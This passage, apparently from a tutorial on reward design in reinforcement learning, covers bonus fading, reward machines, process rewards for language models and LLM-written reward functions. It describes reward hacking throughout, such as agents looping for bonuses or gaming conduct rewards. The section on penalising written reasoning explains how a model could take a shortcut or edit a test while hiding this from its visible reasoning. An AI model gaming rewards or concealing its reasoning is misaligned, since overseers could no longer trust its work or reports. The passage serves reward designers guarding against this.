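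*Fading the rewards out* starts with full bonuses and reduces them to zero during training. The robot gets help early, when it needs it most, and by the end only the task reward remains. Until then, it can exploit the bonuses. If the bonus for taking the pizza out starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over 1,000 episodes, then for the first 250 episodes it stays above 0.75, the earlier threshold for endless looping with γ = 0.95. Fading also gives no further help to a robot that has not served a pizza by the time the bonuses run out, and a robot that has stopped exploring may keep the behaviour it learned from the bonuses.

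Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, developed a version of fading for advice that is hard to write as a potential, such as "go right or down". Their agent learns the value of following the advice separately from the value of the task. The advice strongly influences its actions at first, and that influence gradually shrinks to zero. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning, and the agent still eventually found the optimal policy when the advice was bad.

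They also found an error in an earlier method that turned any advice into a potential and was supposed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Bad advice could permanently mislead the agent. When they corrected the method, good advice no longer made learning faster. A designer who relies on such a guarantee should therefore test it with deliberately bad advice, because tests with good advice would not have revealed this error.

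Bahrpeyma describes a more general remedy, which is to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward before the episode ends. Because later rewards are discounted, the amount subtracted has to be larger than the bonus. With γ = 0.95, a bonus of 2 at step 1 requires subtracting 2/0.95⁷, or 2.86, at step 8. This removes the net gain from any bonus that depends only on what the agent has done so far, including a bonus for novelty.

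### Reward machines for tracking the order of sub-tasks

All these rules need a record of which sub-tasks the robot has completed, and often of their order. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps this record in a small diagram of stages joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with an event that moves the task to another stage and the reward for that move.

Their main example is an agent that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The agent begins in a stage called "no coffee". Picking up coffee moves it to "has coffee", with no reward. Reaching the office with coffee ends the episode with a reward of 1, while reaching it without coffee changes nothing. Stepping on a decoration at either stage ends the episode with a reward of 0.

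Because the agent's state includes the current stage, the agent can learn to act differently in the same corridor depending on whether it has the coffee, as the salt and pepper robot could once its state recorded what was on table 1. For the pizza robot, the machine would have a stage for each number of completed sub-tasks. Moving the cutter above an empty board would not count as cutting, because the arrow for cutting leaves only the stage where the pizza is on the board and the cutter is in the robot's hand.

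Reward machines can also allow sub-tasks in either order, such as collecting coffee and mail, or describe a task that repeats forever. They cannot keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times the robot has visited the oven, because they have a fixed number of stages.

Since the stage is part of the state, the designer can give each stage a potential and keep the guarantee. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate these potentials automatically by treating each arrow as a move that always succeeds. With γ = 0.9, the "has coffee" stage has a value of 1 and the "no coffee" stage a value of 0.9. They use the negatives of these values as potentials, and 0 for every ending. Delivering the coffee then gives a reward of 2, but breaking a decoration gives 0.9 or 1. Delivery is still optimal, though an untrained agent will first find that breaking decorations is rewarded. This shaping helped a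 basic learner on grids, but it lowered performance in a continuous-movement task where the agent had to touch coloured balls in a given order.

Using the diagram to learn more from each step improved the results. If the agent reaches the office without coffee, the program also works out what would have happened at the "has coffee" stage, so the agent learns the way to the office before it has carried a cup there. In one test, a simulated cheetah-like robot ran back and forth between two points and received a reward of 1,000 for each lap. After 30 million steps, the basic learner did no better than chance, while the one that reused its experience completed about nine laps per episode.

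Another version learned a separate skill for each arrow and completed about six laps. It ran at full speed to each point because that finished the current sub-task soonest, so it overshot before it could turn. The learner that completed nine laps slowed down before turning.

Someone still has to draw the diagram and write a detector for each event. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to draw the diagram from a written description of the task and an image, with rewards for sub-tasks such as collecting keys and opening doors. The designer should check that the arrows are right and that the robot can't set off a detector without doing the sub-task, for example by leaning on the scale under the board.

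## Rewarding intermediate steps when training language models

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working before it gives an answer. The designer can give an *outcome reward* for the final answer alone, like the pizza robot's task reward, or add *process rewards* for the intermediate steps. The trade-off is the same as for the pizza robot, but the steps are harder to check. A sensor can detect that a pizza has left the oven but not that a line of reasoning is sound, so process rewards often come from a second trained model, which makes mistakes of its own.

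### Learning from the answer alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large training run based mainly on outcome rewards. For each of about 26,000 mathematics questions, the model received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The developers left out proofs because they are hard to verify.

The learning method, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the results:

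advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers to a question are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

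An outcome reward is also the same whether a correct answer came from valid reasoning or luck. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and the reward of 1 makes it more likely to use that method again.

### Training a process reward model

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of reward on grade-school word problems. They showed people a problem, a reference solution and a solution written by a language model, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that had to be undone before the right answer could be reached. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps as incorrect. They obtained 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

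They then trained a second language model, called a *process reward model*, to predict these labels. Given a partial solution, it estimates the probability that the steps so far are correct. They also trained an outcome reward model, which also predicts after every step but learns only from whether the final answer was right. If a five-step solution goes wrong at step 3, the process model's labels are "correct" for the first two steps and "incorrect" for the rest, while the outcome model's labels are "incorrect" for all five. The outcome model has to learn from many solutions which steps tend to lead to wrong answers, much as AlphaZero learned to value positions from the results of games.

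Surprisingly, the reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, although Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their set of problems.

### How the scores enter training

The simplest use of a reward model involves no further training. The language model writes many solutions, and the reward model picks the best.

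Uesato and colleagues also used the process reward model's scores to produce training examples. At each point in a solution, the language model generated 96 possible next steps, and the researchers used the scores to pick one to continue from. They then trained the language model to imitate the finished solutions.

A designer can also use the score directly as a reward, but this allows the same kind of loop as in the pizza kitchen example. Suppose each step that the scorer accepts earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1. A correct five-step solution earns 1.5, but 30 true but useless statements followed by a wrong answer earn 3.

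One remedy is to reward each step by the change in the score. Suppose a scorer estimates the chance of eventual success at 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after a good step and 0.2 after a mistake, and the final answer is wrong, which counts as 0. The rewards are +0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, which add up to −0.3. As long as the final score is the actual result, 1 or 0, the total is always that result minus the initial 0.3, whatever the estimates in between. This is potential-based shaping without discounting, so even with a bad scorer, a wrong answer can't get a higher total reward than a right one.

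### The comparison from 2022 to 2025

These are some of Uesato and colleagues' results. In each case the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a vote or a reward model selected one:

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Faulty working among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
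| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Step-by-step supervision made little difference to the final answers. It made more difference to the working, although an outcome reward model did as well on this measure as a process reward model. The figures for faulty working are rough, since the 3.4% would be 0% if both human raters had to agree on an error and 6.8% if one were enough.

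Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder competition problems, with a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more labels. Their labellers judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers chose solutions that had a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly, because the model must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. In a smaller experiment, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as random selection did.

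The score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct, so a single bad step could make the score very low. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60, but if one of them falls to 10%, the score drops to 0.06.

Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%. This comparison is unfair because the two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions. But process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison on identical solutions, where the large process reward model provided the labels instead of humans.

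Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so their scorer only had to rank solutions that had not been optimised to score well. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps pushing the model towards whatever the scorer overrates.

This was one of the reasons *DeepSeek-R1* gave for not using process reward models. The developers had tried one early on. They expected any learned scorer to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would take more computing power and complicate the process. They also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, or to tell whether a step was correct. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and human labels would not scale. They still considered such models good at ranking finished answers, which fits Lightman and colleagues' result, and they wrote that their failure did not prove the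 approach unworkable.

### Getting step labels without people

Much of the work since then has focused on making the labels cheaper. The most common method is to have the model continue from a given step several times and measure how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. At that rate, a ten-step solution takes 80 extra continuations. The scores can also mislead, because a model may recover from a mistake or fail after a good step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that such labels are often worse than human ones, and that keeping only those on which two methods agree improves them.

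The method also works only if the designer can restore a situation exactly. This is easy with text, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a real robot can't be reset at will. An agent that has already sent an email can't be returned to its earlier situation either.

Computer proof checkers provide more reliable labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a model that reads proofs written in ordinary language. DeepSeek's developers left out proof problems because they had no way to check them.

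*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to train a model to judge the steps of a solution without step labels. The model reads a solution, judges each step, then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on this prediction, but checking the steps helps it predict correctly, so it learns to check them. A fairly small model trained on 3,200 solutions scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical working, ahead of every other trained process reward model in the comparison. This supports Uesato and colleagues' earlier observation that a model can learn to judge steps from outcomes. It does not show how accurate the scorer would remain if another model were trained to earn high scores from it.

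### Where the comparison stands in 2026

Outcome rewards are still the norm. Yang and colleagues write that a language model's reward is typically zero until the end, and that nearly all methods assign credit from the total return instead of estimating the value of intermediate states.

A direct comparison in small models nevertheless favoured process rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained models on the same kind of grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues had used, and measured the share of correct final answers:

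| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

The ten-point gap between the two pure rewards is too large to be explained by the choice of 1,319 test questions, which would typically shift a score by about a point. The dip at 10% process reward is harder to explain and may be due to chance variation in training. The result fits the earlier argument that extra rewards help limited learners most, since a small model more often fails every attempt at a question and then learns nothing from the outcome. It may not hold for the largest models, which can already solve nearly all such problems.

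*VeriGate* (2026) repeats an old warning that models trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit its systematic errors without reasoning any better, and argues that such scores should not be the main reward.

Persuasive writing does not affect a programmed check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) breaks a task into operations with declared input and output types, and checks each step against them. A step that should return a list of dates fails if it returns a paragraph. But a list of the wrong dates has the right type, so the check covers only part of what a human reader would look for.

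When a model retrieves documents while it reasons, its steps also need to be checked against those documents. The scorer in *PRO-Step* (2026) checks whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it, because a step can be logically valid but rely on a fact that appears in none of them.

### Sub-task rewards for agents that act

When a model acts in a kitchen or on a website, even a perfect reader might be unable to tell whether a single action was right. If the model is looking for a cup, opening a cupboard is a good move only if the cup is inside. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that designers therefore have to estimate an action's merit from the eventual outcome. But they can often detect sub-goals directly, as the pizza designer could.

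Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, trained a small model that sees images and gives commands in simulated households. A typical task is to wash an apple and put it in the fridge. The rewards were:

- 4 for completing the task;
- 1 for each sub-goal, such as a washed apple, but only the first time;
- −0.5 for an impossible action, such as picking up an object with a full hand.

With these rewards, the last step is worth attempting even when success is unlikely. Success earns 5 (for the final sub-goal plus the task) and failure loses 0.5, so the expected reward is positive whenever the attempt succeeds more than one time in eleven.

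On kinds of household tasks it had not seen in training, the agent succeeded 46% of the time with the task reward alone and 60% with sub-goal rewards and penalties added. Adding only one of the two helped much less. In shorter tasks with a robot arm, adding both raised success by only 2.1 percentage points, as one would expect if they mainly help assign credit over long runs.

The rewards for the robot arm contain a possible loophole. The arm earned 3 for success, 1 for first approaching each relevant object, and 0.5 at every turn for describing the scene accurately. With one relevant object and no discounting, finishing in five turns earns 6.5, while describing the scene for all 15 turns without finishing earns 8.5. Chen and colleagues advise making the success reward larger than all other rewards combined, but theirs isn't. Reinforcement learning still raised the arm's success rate from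 40.0% to 48.3%. The agent had first learned from examples of completed tasks, which may have kept it from discovering that it could earn more by not finishing.

The unit to which credit was assigned mattered about as much as the extra rewards. Chen and colleagues treated everything the model wrote in one turn as a single action and estimated one value per turn instead of one per token. This raised success from 48% to 60% on the household tasks and from 35.4% to 43.8% with the robot arm. The value of a turn is easier to estimate than the value of half a sentence because the surroundings change and a reward can arrive after each turn. All of these tests took place in simulation.

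### Search agents and unsubmitted forms

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an agent that answered questions by searching for documents and could earn extra rewards even when it failed to answer correctly. Its total reward was a weighted sum of the answer's overlap with the correct one and several measures of the agent's behaviour, including whether the retrieved text supported the answer and how many searches it made.

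Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers in separate tests fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. By then the agent made about one search per question and nearly always gave an answer that its documents appeared to support, which made its research look more careful. Training collapsed soon afterwards, and collapsed again after Verma doubled the maximum response length.

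Verma's solution was to multiply the conduct rewards by a number that depends on the answer:

reward = F + F × sigmoid(F) × (conduct rewards − penalties)

F is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, and sigmoid(F) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose one response has no overlap but earns 0.5 for conduct, and another has an overlap of 0.4 but earns nothing for conduct. The plain sum scores the first 0.5 and the second 0.4, whereas the new formula scores the first 0 and the second 0.4. Verma reports that the agent then stopped trading correct answers for good conduct. This is one developer's experience with one small agent, but the earlier failure is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

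As a side effect, the formula also removes the penalties when the agent is wrong, so an agent that expects to be wrong loses no reward by making 20 pointless searches.

Verma gives a similar warning about agents that fill in web forms, but without results from a training run. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 for each field it fills in and 1 for submitting the form. Filling in six fields and submitting earns 2.2, but refilling the same fields for 40 actions earns 8. Rewarding each field only once would stop the repetition, but an agent that filled in all six and never submitted would still earn 1.2. Verma recommends making the rewards for fields depend on the real goal, so that an unsubmitted form earns nothing. The withheld bonus in the pizza kitchen example works the same way and has the same drawback for beginners.

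The designer therefore sets different conditions for different rewards. Penalties for unsafe actions, malformed commands and endless repetition apply whether or not the run succeeds. Rewards for progress depend on the state of the page, such as whether a field contains the correct postcode, and not on whether the agent clicked on it. The agent receives rewards for efficiency only after success or confirmed progress, because otherwise giving up would be the most efficient choice. Early in training, the designer can relax this condition so that partial progress still earns some reward.

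### Penalising written reasoning

Lightman and colleagues saw a safety benefit in process supervision because it directly rewards a model for following reasoning that people approve of. This assumes that the written reasoning still reflects how the model reached its result. Penalizing the reasoning itself can weaken that connection.

Suppose a designer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. An honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and earns a reward of 1 when it does, a shortcut always earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.5. The average reward is then 0.6 for an honest attempt, 0.5 for a shortcut the model mentions and 1 for a shortcut it doesn't mention. The penalty discourages the model from mentioning the shortcut, but taking it silently still earns the most. If the model learned to do this, someone who read only its reasoning might think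 the penalty had worked.

The same danger is smaller when the text is the work itself, as in a proof, where removing a false step changes the proof. But a model that writes "I'll edit the test instead of fixing the program" can edit the test just as well without writing that sentence. A designer who wants to discourage the edit should check the test file and penalise the change there, without penalising the reasoning, so that people can still learn from it.

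## Testing and revising a reward function

Most designers arrive at a reward function by trial and error. When Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest one this way. Arithmetic can remove many faults before training, but others appear only once an agent starts to learn. A designer can make the process more reliable by following the same steps each time:

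1. Define success without referring to the reward. For the pizza robot, a run might succeed if the customer gets a cut pizza and nothing breaks.
2. Calculate what good runs, bad runs and doing nothing would earn, as with the driving rewards, and check that better runs earn more.
3. Train the agent briefly.
4. Compare its average reward with its success rate.
5. Watch some of its runs, including successful ones.
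6. Change one term of the reward, so that any change in behaviour has one likely cause.
7. Train again from scratch under conditions that played no part in the design, such as a different oven or new random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run).

Comparing reward with success would expose the pizza robot that loops at the oven and never serves, but not the one that loops and then serves at the last moment. The designer therefore also has to watch the robot and include a time limit in the definition of success.

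### Checking the order before training

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the second step into a score. A person who knows the task compares pairs of runs and says which is better. The designer then checks which run in each pair has the higher return:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

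Suppose a person prefers serving at once to looping and then serving, and prefers both to looping throughout. With the earlier reward of 1 each time the pizza leaves the oven and 10 for serving it, the returns are 11, 57 and 50. These match the person's preference on only one of the three pairs, so the score is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. If the robot gets the oven reward only once per episode, the returns are 11, 11 and 1. They now match the person's preference on two pairs and tie on the third, for a score of 0.82. A small penalty for each time step breaks the tie and raises the score to 1.

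The score depends on which runs the person sees. If the list contained only serving at once and doing nothing, the original faulty reward would also score 1. The check therefore can't replace training, which may produce behaviour that nobody thought to put on the list.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the score with 11 practitioners, who set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preferences and the returns under their current weights. Six also saw the score. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five's. With such small groups, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Setting the weights was still slow with the score. People who saw it adjusted their weights 44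 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't.

### What experts do by trial and error

Booth and colleagues studied reward design in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. It counts as fed if it ate on the previous step, and success is the number of steps on which it is fed. The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

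| Reward function | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The success measure itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Good with γ = 0.8, bad with γ = 0.99 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Good with the DDQN method, bad with A2C | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One expert's faulty reward | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |

The researchers trained a basic learner on 5,196 such reward functions. With the reward function in the second row, agents were fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps when the discount factor γ was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Rankings of the reward functions under different discount factors or learning rates were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order. Correlations between rankings of 107 reward functions under four learning methods ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

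Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each score averaged only ten training runs. A different γ can also change which policy is best. But a different learning rate leaves the task unchanged, and the correlation in that case was only 0.11. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, meaning that the designer has adjusted the reward to suit one learner and it may not suit another.

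In one study, 30 experts, over half of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning method and its settings. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each. Nearly all (97%) departed from the simple success measure, although every available method could learn from it.

The share of final reward functions that expressed the task correctly was 83% when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 experts whose results allowed the comparison, 15 had tried a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard learning method. One expert tried a reward function that led to about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN, then submitted one that led to about 1,000.

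The main cause of faulty rewards was that experts (83% of them) rated how good each state was without working out how the rewards would add up. The last row of the table looks sensible as a rating, since being fed and not thirsty is best and being hungry and thirsty is worst. But an agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 per step. If it goes to eat, it earns 1 per step for about ten steps before thirst returns, a gain of about 7 relative to staying. If the water is nine steps away, walking back at −1 per step then loses it nearly 12 relative to staying, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

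Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a fixed statement of the task and once as a setting the designer can adjust to help a particular learner. This is the earlier distinction between an objective reward and an internal one. It also makes comparing learning methods fairer, because they are all judged by the fixed version.

### Rewards written by language models

A reward function is usually a short program, so a language model can write one from a description of the task and the data available in the simulator. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) credit Eureka, a 2023 system, with introducing this approach as a repeated search. Eureka's language model writes several reward functions, and a separate agent trains on each. The system keeps the best one, gives the model statistics on each term of the reward, and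 prompts it for improved versions.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treated reward design as debugging. They used grid worlds such as DoorKey, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function, and an agent trained on it for 500 episodes. The model then received its own code, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, and rewrote the function. After up to three revisions, a new agent trained from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

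Two failures recurred in the first attempts. In one, which the researchers call *reward flooding*, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each forward move, so 50 moves earned 1. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. The other failure was misunderstanding the environment, for example by treating the code for "turn left" as a direction of travel. A few functions had bonuses too small to have much effect.

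These are the success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Task reward only | First attempt | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
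| LavaGap (avoid lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Added rewards greatly improved success on the larger DoorKey task, which the agent almost never solved without them. In LavaGap, where the agent already succeeded in 64.4% of episodes, the first version of the added rewards reduced success to 38.2%, and revising them recovered only part of the loss. A designer should therefore always compare added rewards with the task reward alone.

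In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door, and the agent succeeded in 29% of its trial episodes. The model removed the holding reward and added one for reaching new parts of the grid, and success rose to 67%. With larger bonuses, it rose to 78%. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses and penalised the agent for staying still too long, and the new agent reached 99%. This agent also had six times as much training, which explains part of the last increase. Each revision changed several terms at once, so the results don't show which changes mattered.

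### A warning rule and its false alarms

Wang and colleagues compared reward and success automatically, using two rules. If the average reward, including bonuses, is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 0.2, the first rule flags possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, the second rule flags that the bonuses may be too weak.

The first rule can't distinguish an agent that has found a loophole from one that is halfway through learning. A pizza robot that earns 8 for its first four sub-tasks and has not yet learned to serve would trigger the rule even if the rewards were sound. False alarms seem to have reduced success in KeyCorridor. In a small test with three runs per version, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed this rule. The rule also misses the pizza robot that loops before serving, because its success rate is high.

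The rule failed on two simulated running robots. Their tasks have no endpoint to reach, so the program recorded a success rate of 0 even though the average reward was around 2,000. The warning therefore appeared after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is falling or has stopped rising. This stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve the running. For the one-legged robot Hopper, training longer on the ordinary reward worked much better than any revision.

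### Whether the revisions caused the improvement

The revised rewards had several advantages over the first attempts, including extra training episodes and better instructions to the language model. Extra training explains little, since 4,500 episodes on the task reward alone brought success on the larger DoorKey grid to only 4.7%. The instructions mattered much more:

| What the language model received when revising | DoorKey, larger grid | KeyCorridor |
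|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about this particular reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Most of the gain in KeyCorridor came from the general list, which the model could have used on its first attempt. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison, in which the first attempt had the same list and a complete description of the environment. They used three language models and two tasks:

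| Model | DoorKey, first attempt → revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

Revision raised the average in five of the six cases, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction. The correction is needed because testing six differences gives six chances to mistake luck for an effect. The clearest case was Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where revision improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. Chance alone would make all four changes go in the same direction one time in eight, so this test could not have given a convincing result.

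Ten runs are too few to detect moderate effects when results vary this much, so revision may still help. The experiment suggests that a designer should first give the model a full description of the environment and a list of known mistakes. Another reasonable option is to have the model write several reward functions, try each briefly and keep the best. With three candidates, this reached 92.3% on the larger DoorKey grid and 60.1% on KeyCorridor.

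### Success without following the instruction

A success rate can be misleading if the test for success leaves out part of the task. One task used by Lee and colleagues required a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while maintaining contact. The benchmark checked only whether the package arrived, so a robot trained with a reward from Eureka passed by throwing it to the target. Eureka could not detect the problem because it received only numerical feedback, with no visual record of the robot's movements.

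In the Reward Design Agent, a model that can interpret images splits the instruction into sub-tasks, analyses videos of the trained robot, scores each sub-task, describes what went wrong and then revises the reward code. In the package task, the robot soon succeeded every time, but by leaning its body against the box. The model detected that the hands were barely touching the box, and scaled the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0, pushing the box forward earns nothing, whereas scaling by the average of 0.4 would still reward pushing with one hand.

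A separate model, GPT-4.1, rated from video how well the robots followed their instructions:

| Tasks | System | Followed the instruction (0 to 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 90% |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 87% |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 42% |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | 52% |

On the humanoid tasks, the robots that followed their instructions more closely succeeded less often, perhaps because throwing a package is easier than pushing it properly. In a further test on two tasks, adding the video analysis to a version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82 and the success rate from 55% to 83%. Lee and colleagues used one OpenAI model to guide the revisions and another to judge the results, so both may miss the same errors, and human ratings would be stronger evidence. The method also takes a lot of computation,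 since testing eight candidates in each of five rounds requires 40 training runs for a single humanoid task.

### Measuring incentives in a cooking game

A designer can also measure what a reward encourages without waiting for an agent to learn it. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, did this in Overcooked, a game in which two chefs make and deliver soup. In their main layout, a counter separates the chefs, so one has to pass ingredients and dishes to the other, who cooks. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20, which the chefs share equally, but they can start cooking with fewer. The game also has built-in bonuses for sub-tasks:

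- 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot;
- 3 for picking up a dish when it is useful;
- 5 for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not it matches the order.

Each bonus goes to the chef who performs the action. Leaving dishes aside, the cook earns 3 + 5 = 8 from a soup with one onion. A soup with three onions earns the cook 9 + 5 + 10 = 24, which is also 8 per onion. The cook therefore earns no more per onion by making a proper soup, and a beginner will discover the one-onion soup much sooner. In 150 test episodes, chefs trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups. All were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

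Urgun and Gungor restored recorded situations in the simulator and ran one step twice, once with the chef acting and once with the chef standing still. The difference in reward is the immediate incentive to act. A language model used these measurements to revise the reward:

| Reward | Incentive to start an invalid soup | Incentive to pick one up | Delivery reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0 | +5.00 | 2.0 |
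| Penalties for invalid soups | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| Shared credit for adding ingredients | −0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Same, with the pickup incentive corrected | −0.50 | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Same, with credit to the supplier for valid soups | −0.50 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

The penalties removed the bad incentive, but the chefs then delivered nothing. The chef who supplied the onions still received no bonus when the other put them in the pot. Once the two chefs shared that bonus, they learned to cooperate. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

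A separate experiment changed only who received the credit. In the final reward, an ingredient in the pot earned the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5. When the cook received all 6, the team still earned 6 per ingredient, but the delivery reward fell from about 68 to 0.4. The supplier had stopped passing ingredients. The split matters only when each agent learns from its own reward, because agents that learn from the team's total receive the same reward either way.

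### Repeating the test on fresh runs

Urgun and Gungor chose their final reward partly because it earned 128.7 in one development run. It averaged 87.2 in five new runs with unused seeds and about 68 in another five. A designer who picks the best of several noisy results usually picks one that was partly lucky. The same thing happened to Booth and colleagues. One of their reward functions led to about 232,000 fed steps with DDQN in the first ten runs, but only about 139,000 in 30 new ones.

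New runs can also change how methods compare. In the first five new runs, the agent with measured incentives did clearly better than an otherwise identical language-model agent without them, which averaged 37.3, and a Eureka-style search, which averaged 65.1. With twice as much training, the Eureka-style reward nearly caught up, at 163.1 compared with 168.0. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so repeating the searches might rank the methods differently.

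A reward function learned from human preferences also needs to be tested by training a new agent on it from scratch. Researchers often judge it by the agent that trained alongside it, but *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that a new agent can fail to learn from the same reward function. The first agent also trained on earlier versions of the reward function, and may have learned good behaviour from them that it would not have learned from the final version alone.

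For the pizza robot, the designer could set aside one oven and a few random seeds until the reward is finished. If the robot fails on them and the designer changes the reward in response, the next test needs a different oven and new seeds.

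## Judging what the agent has learned from its rewards

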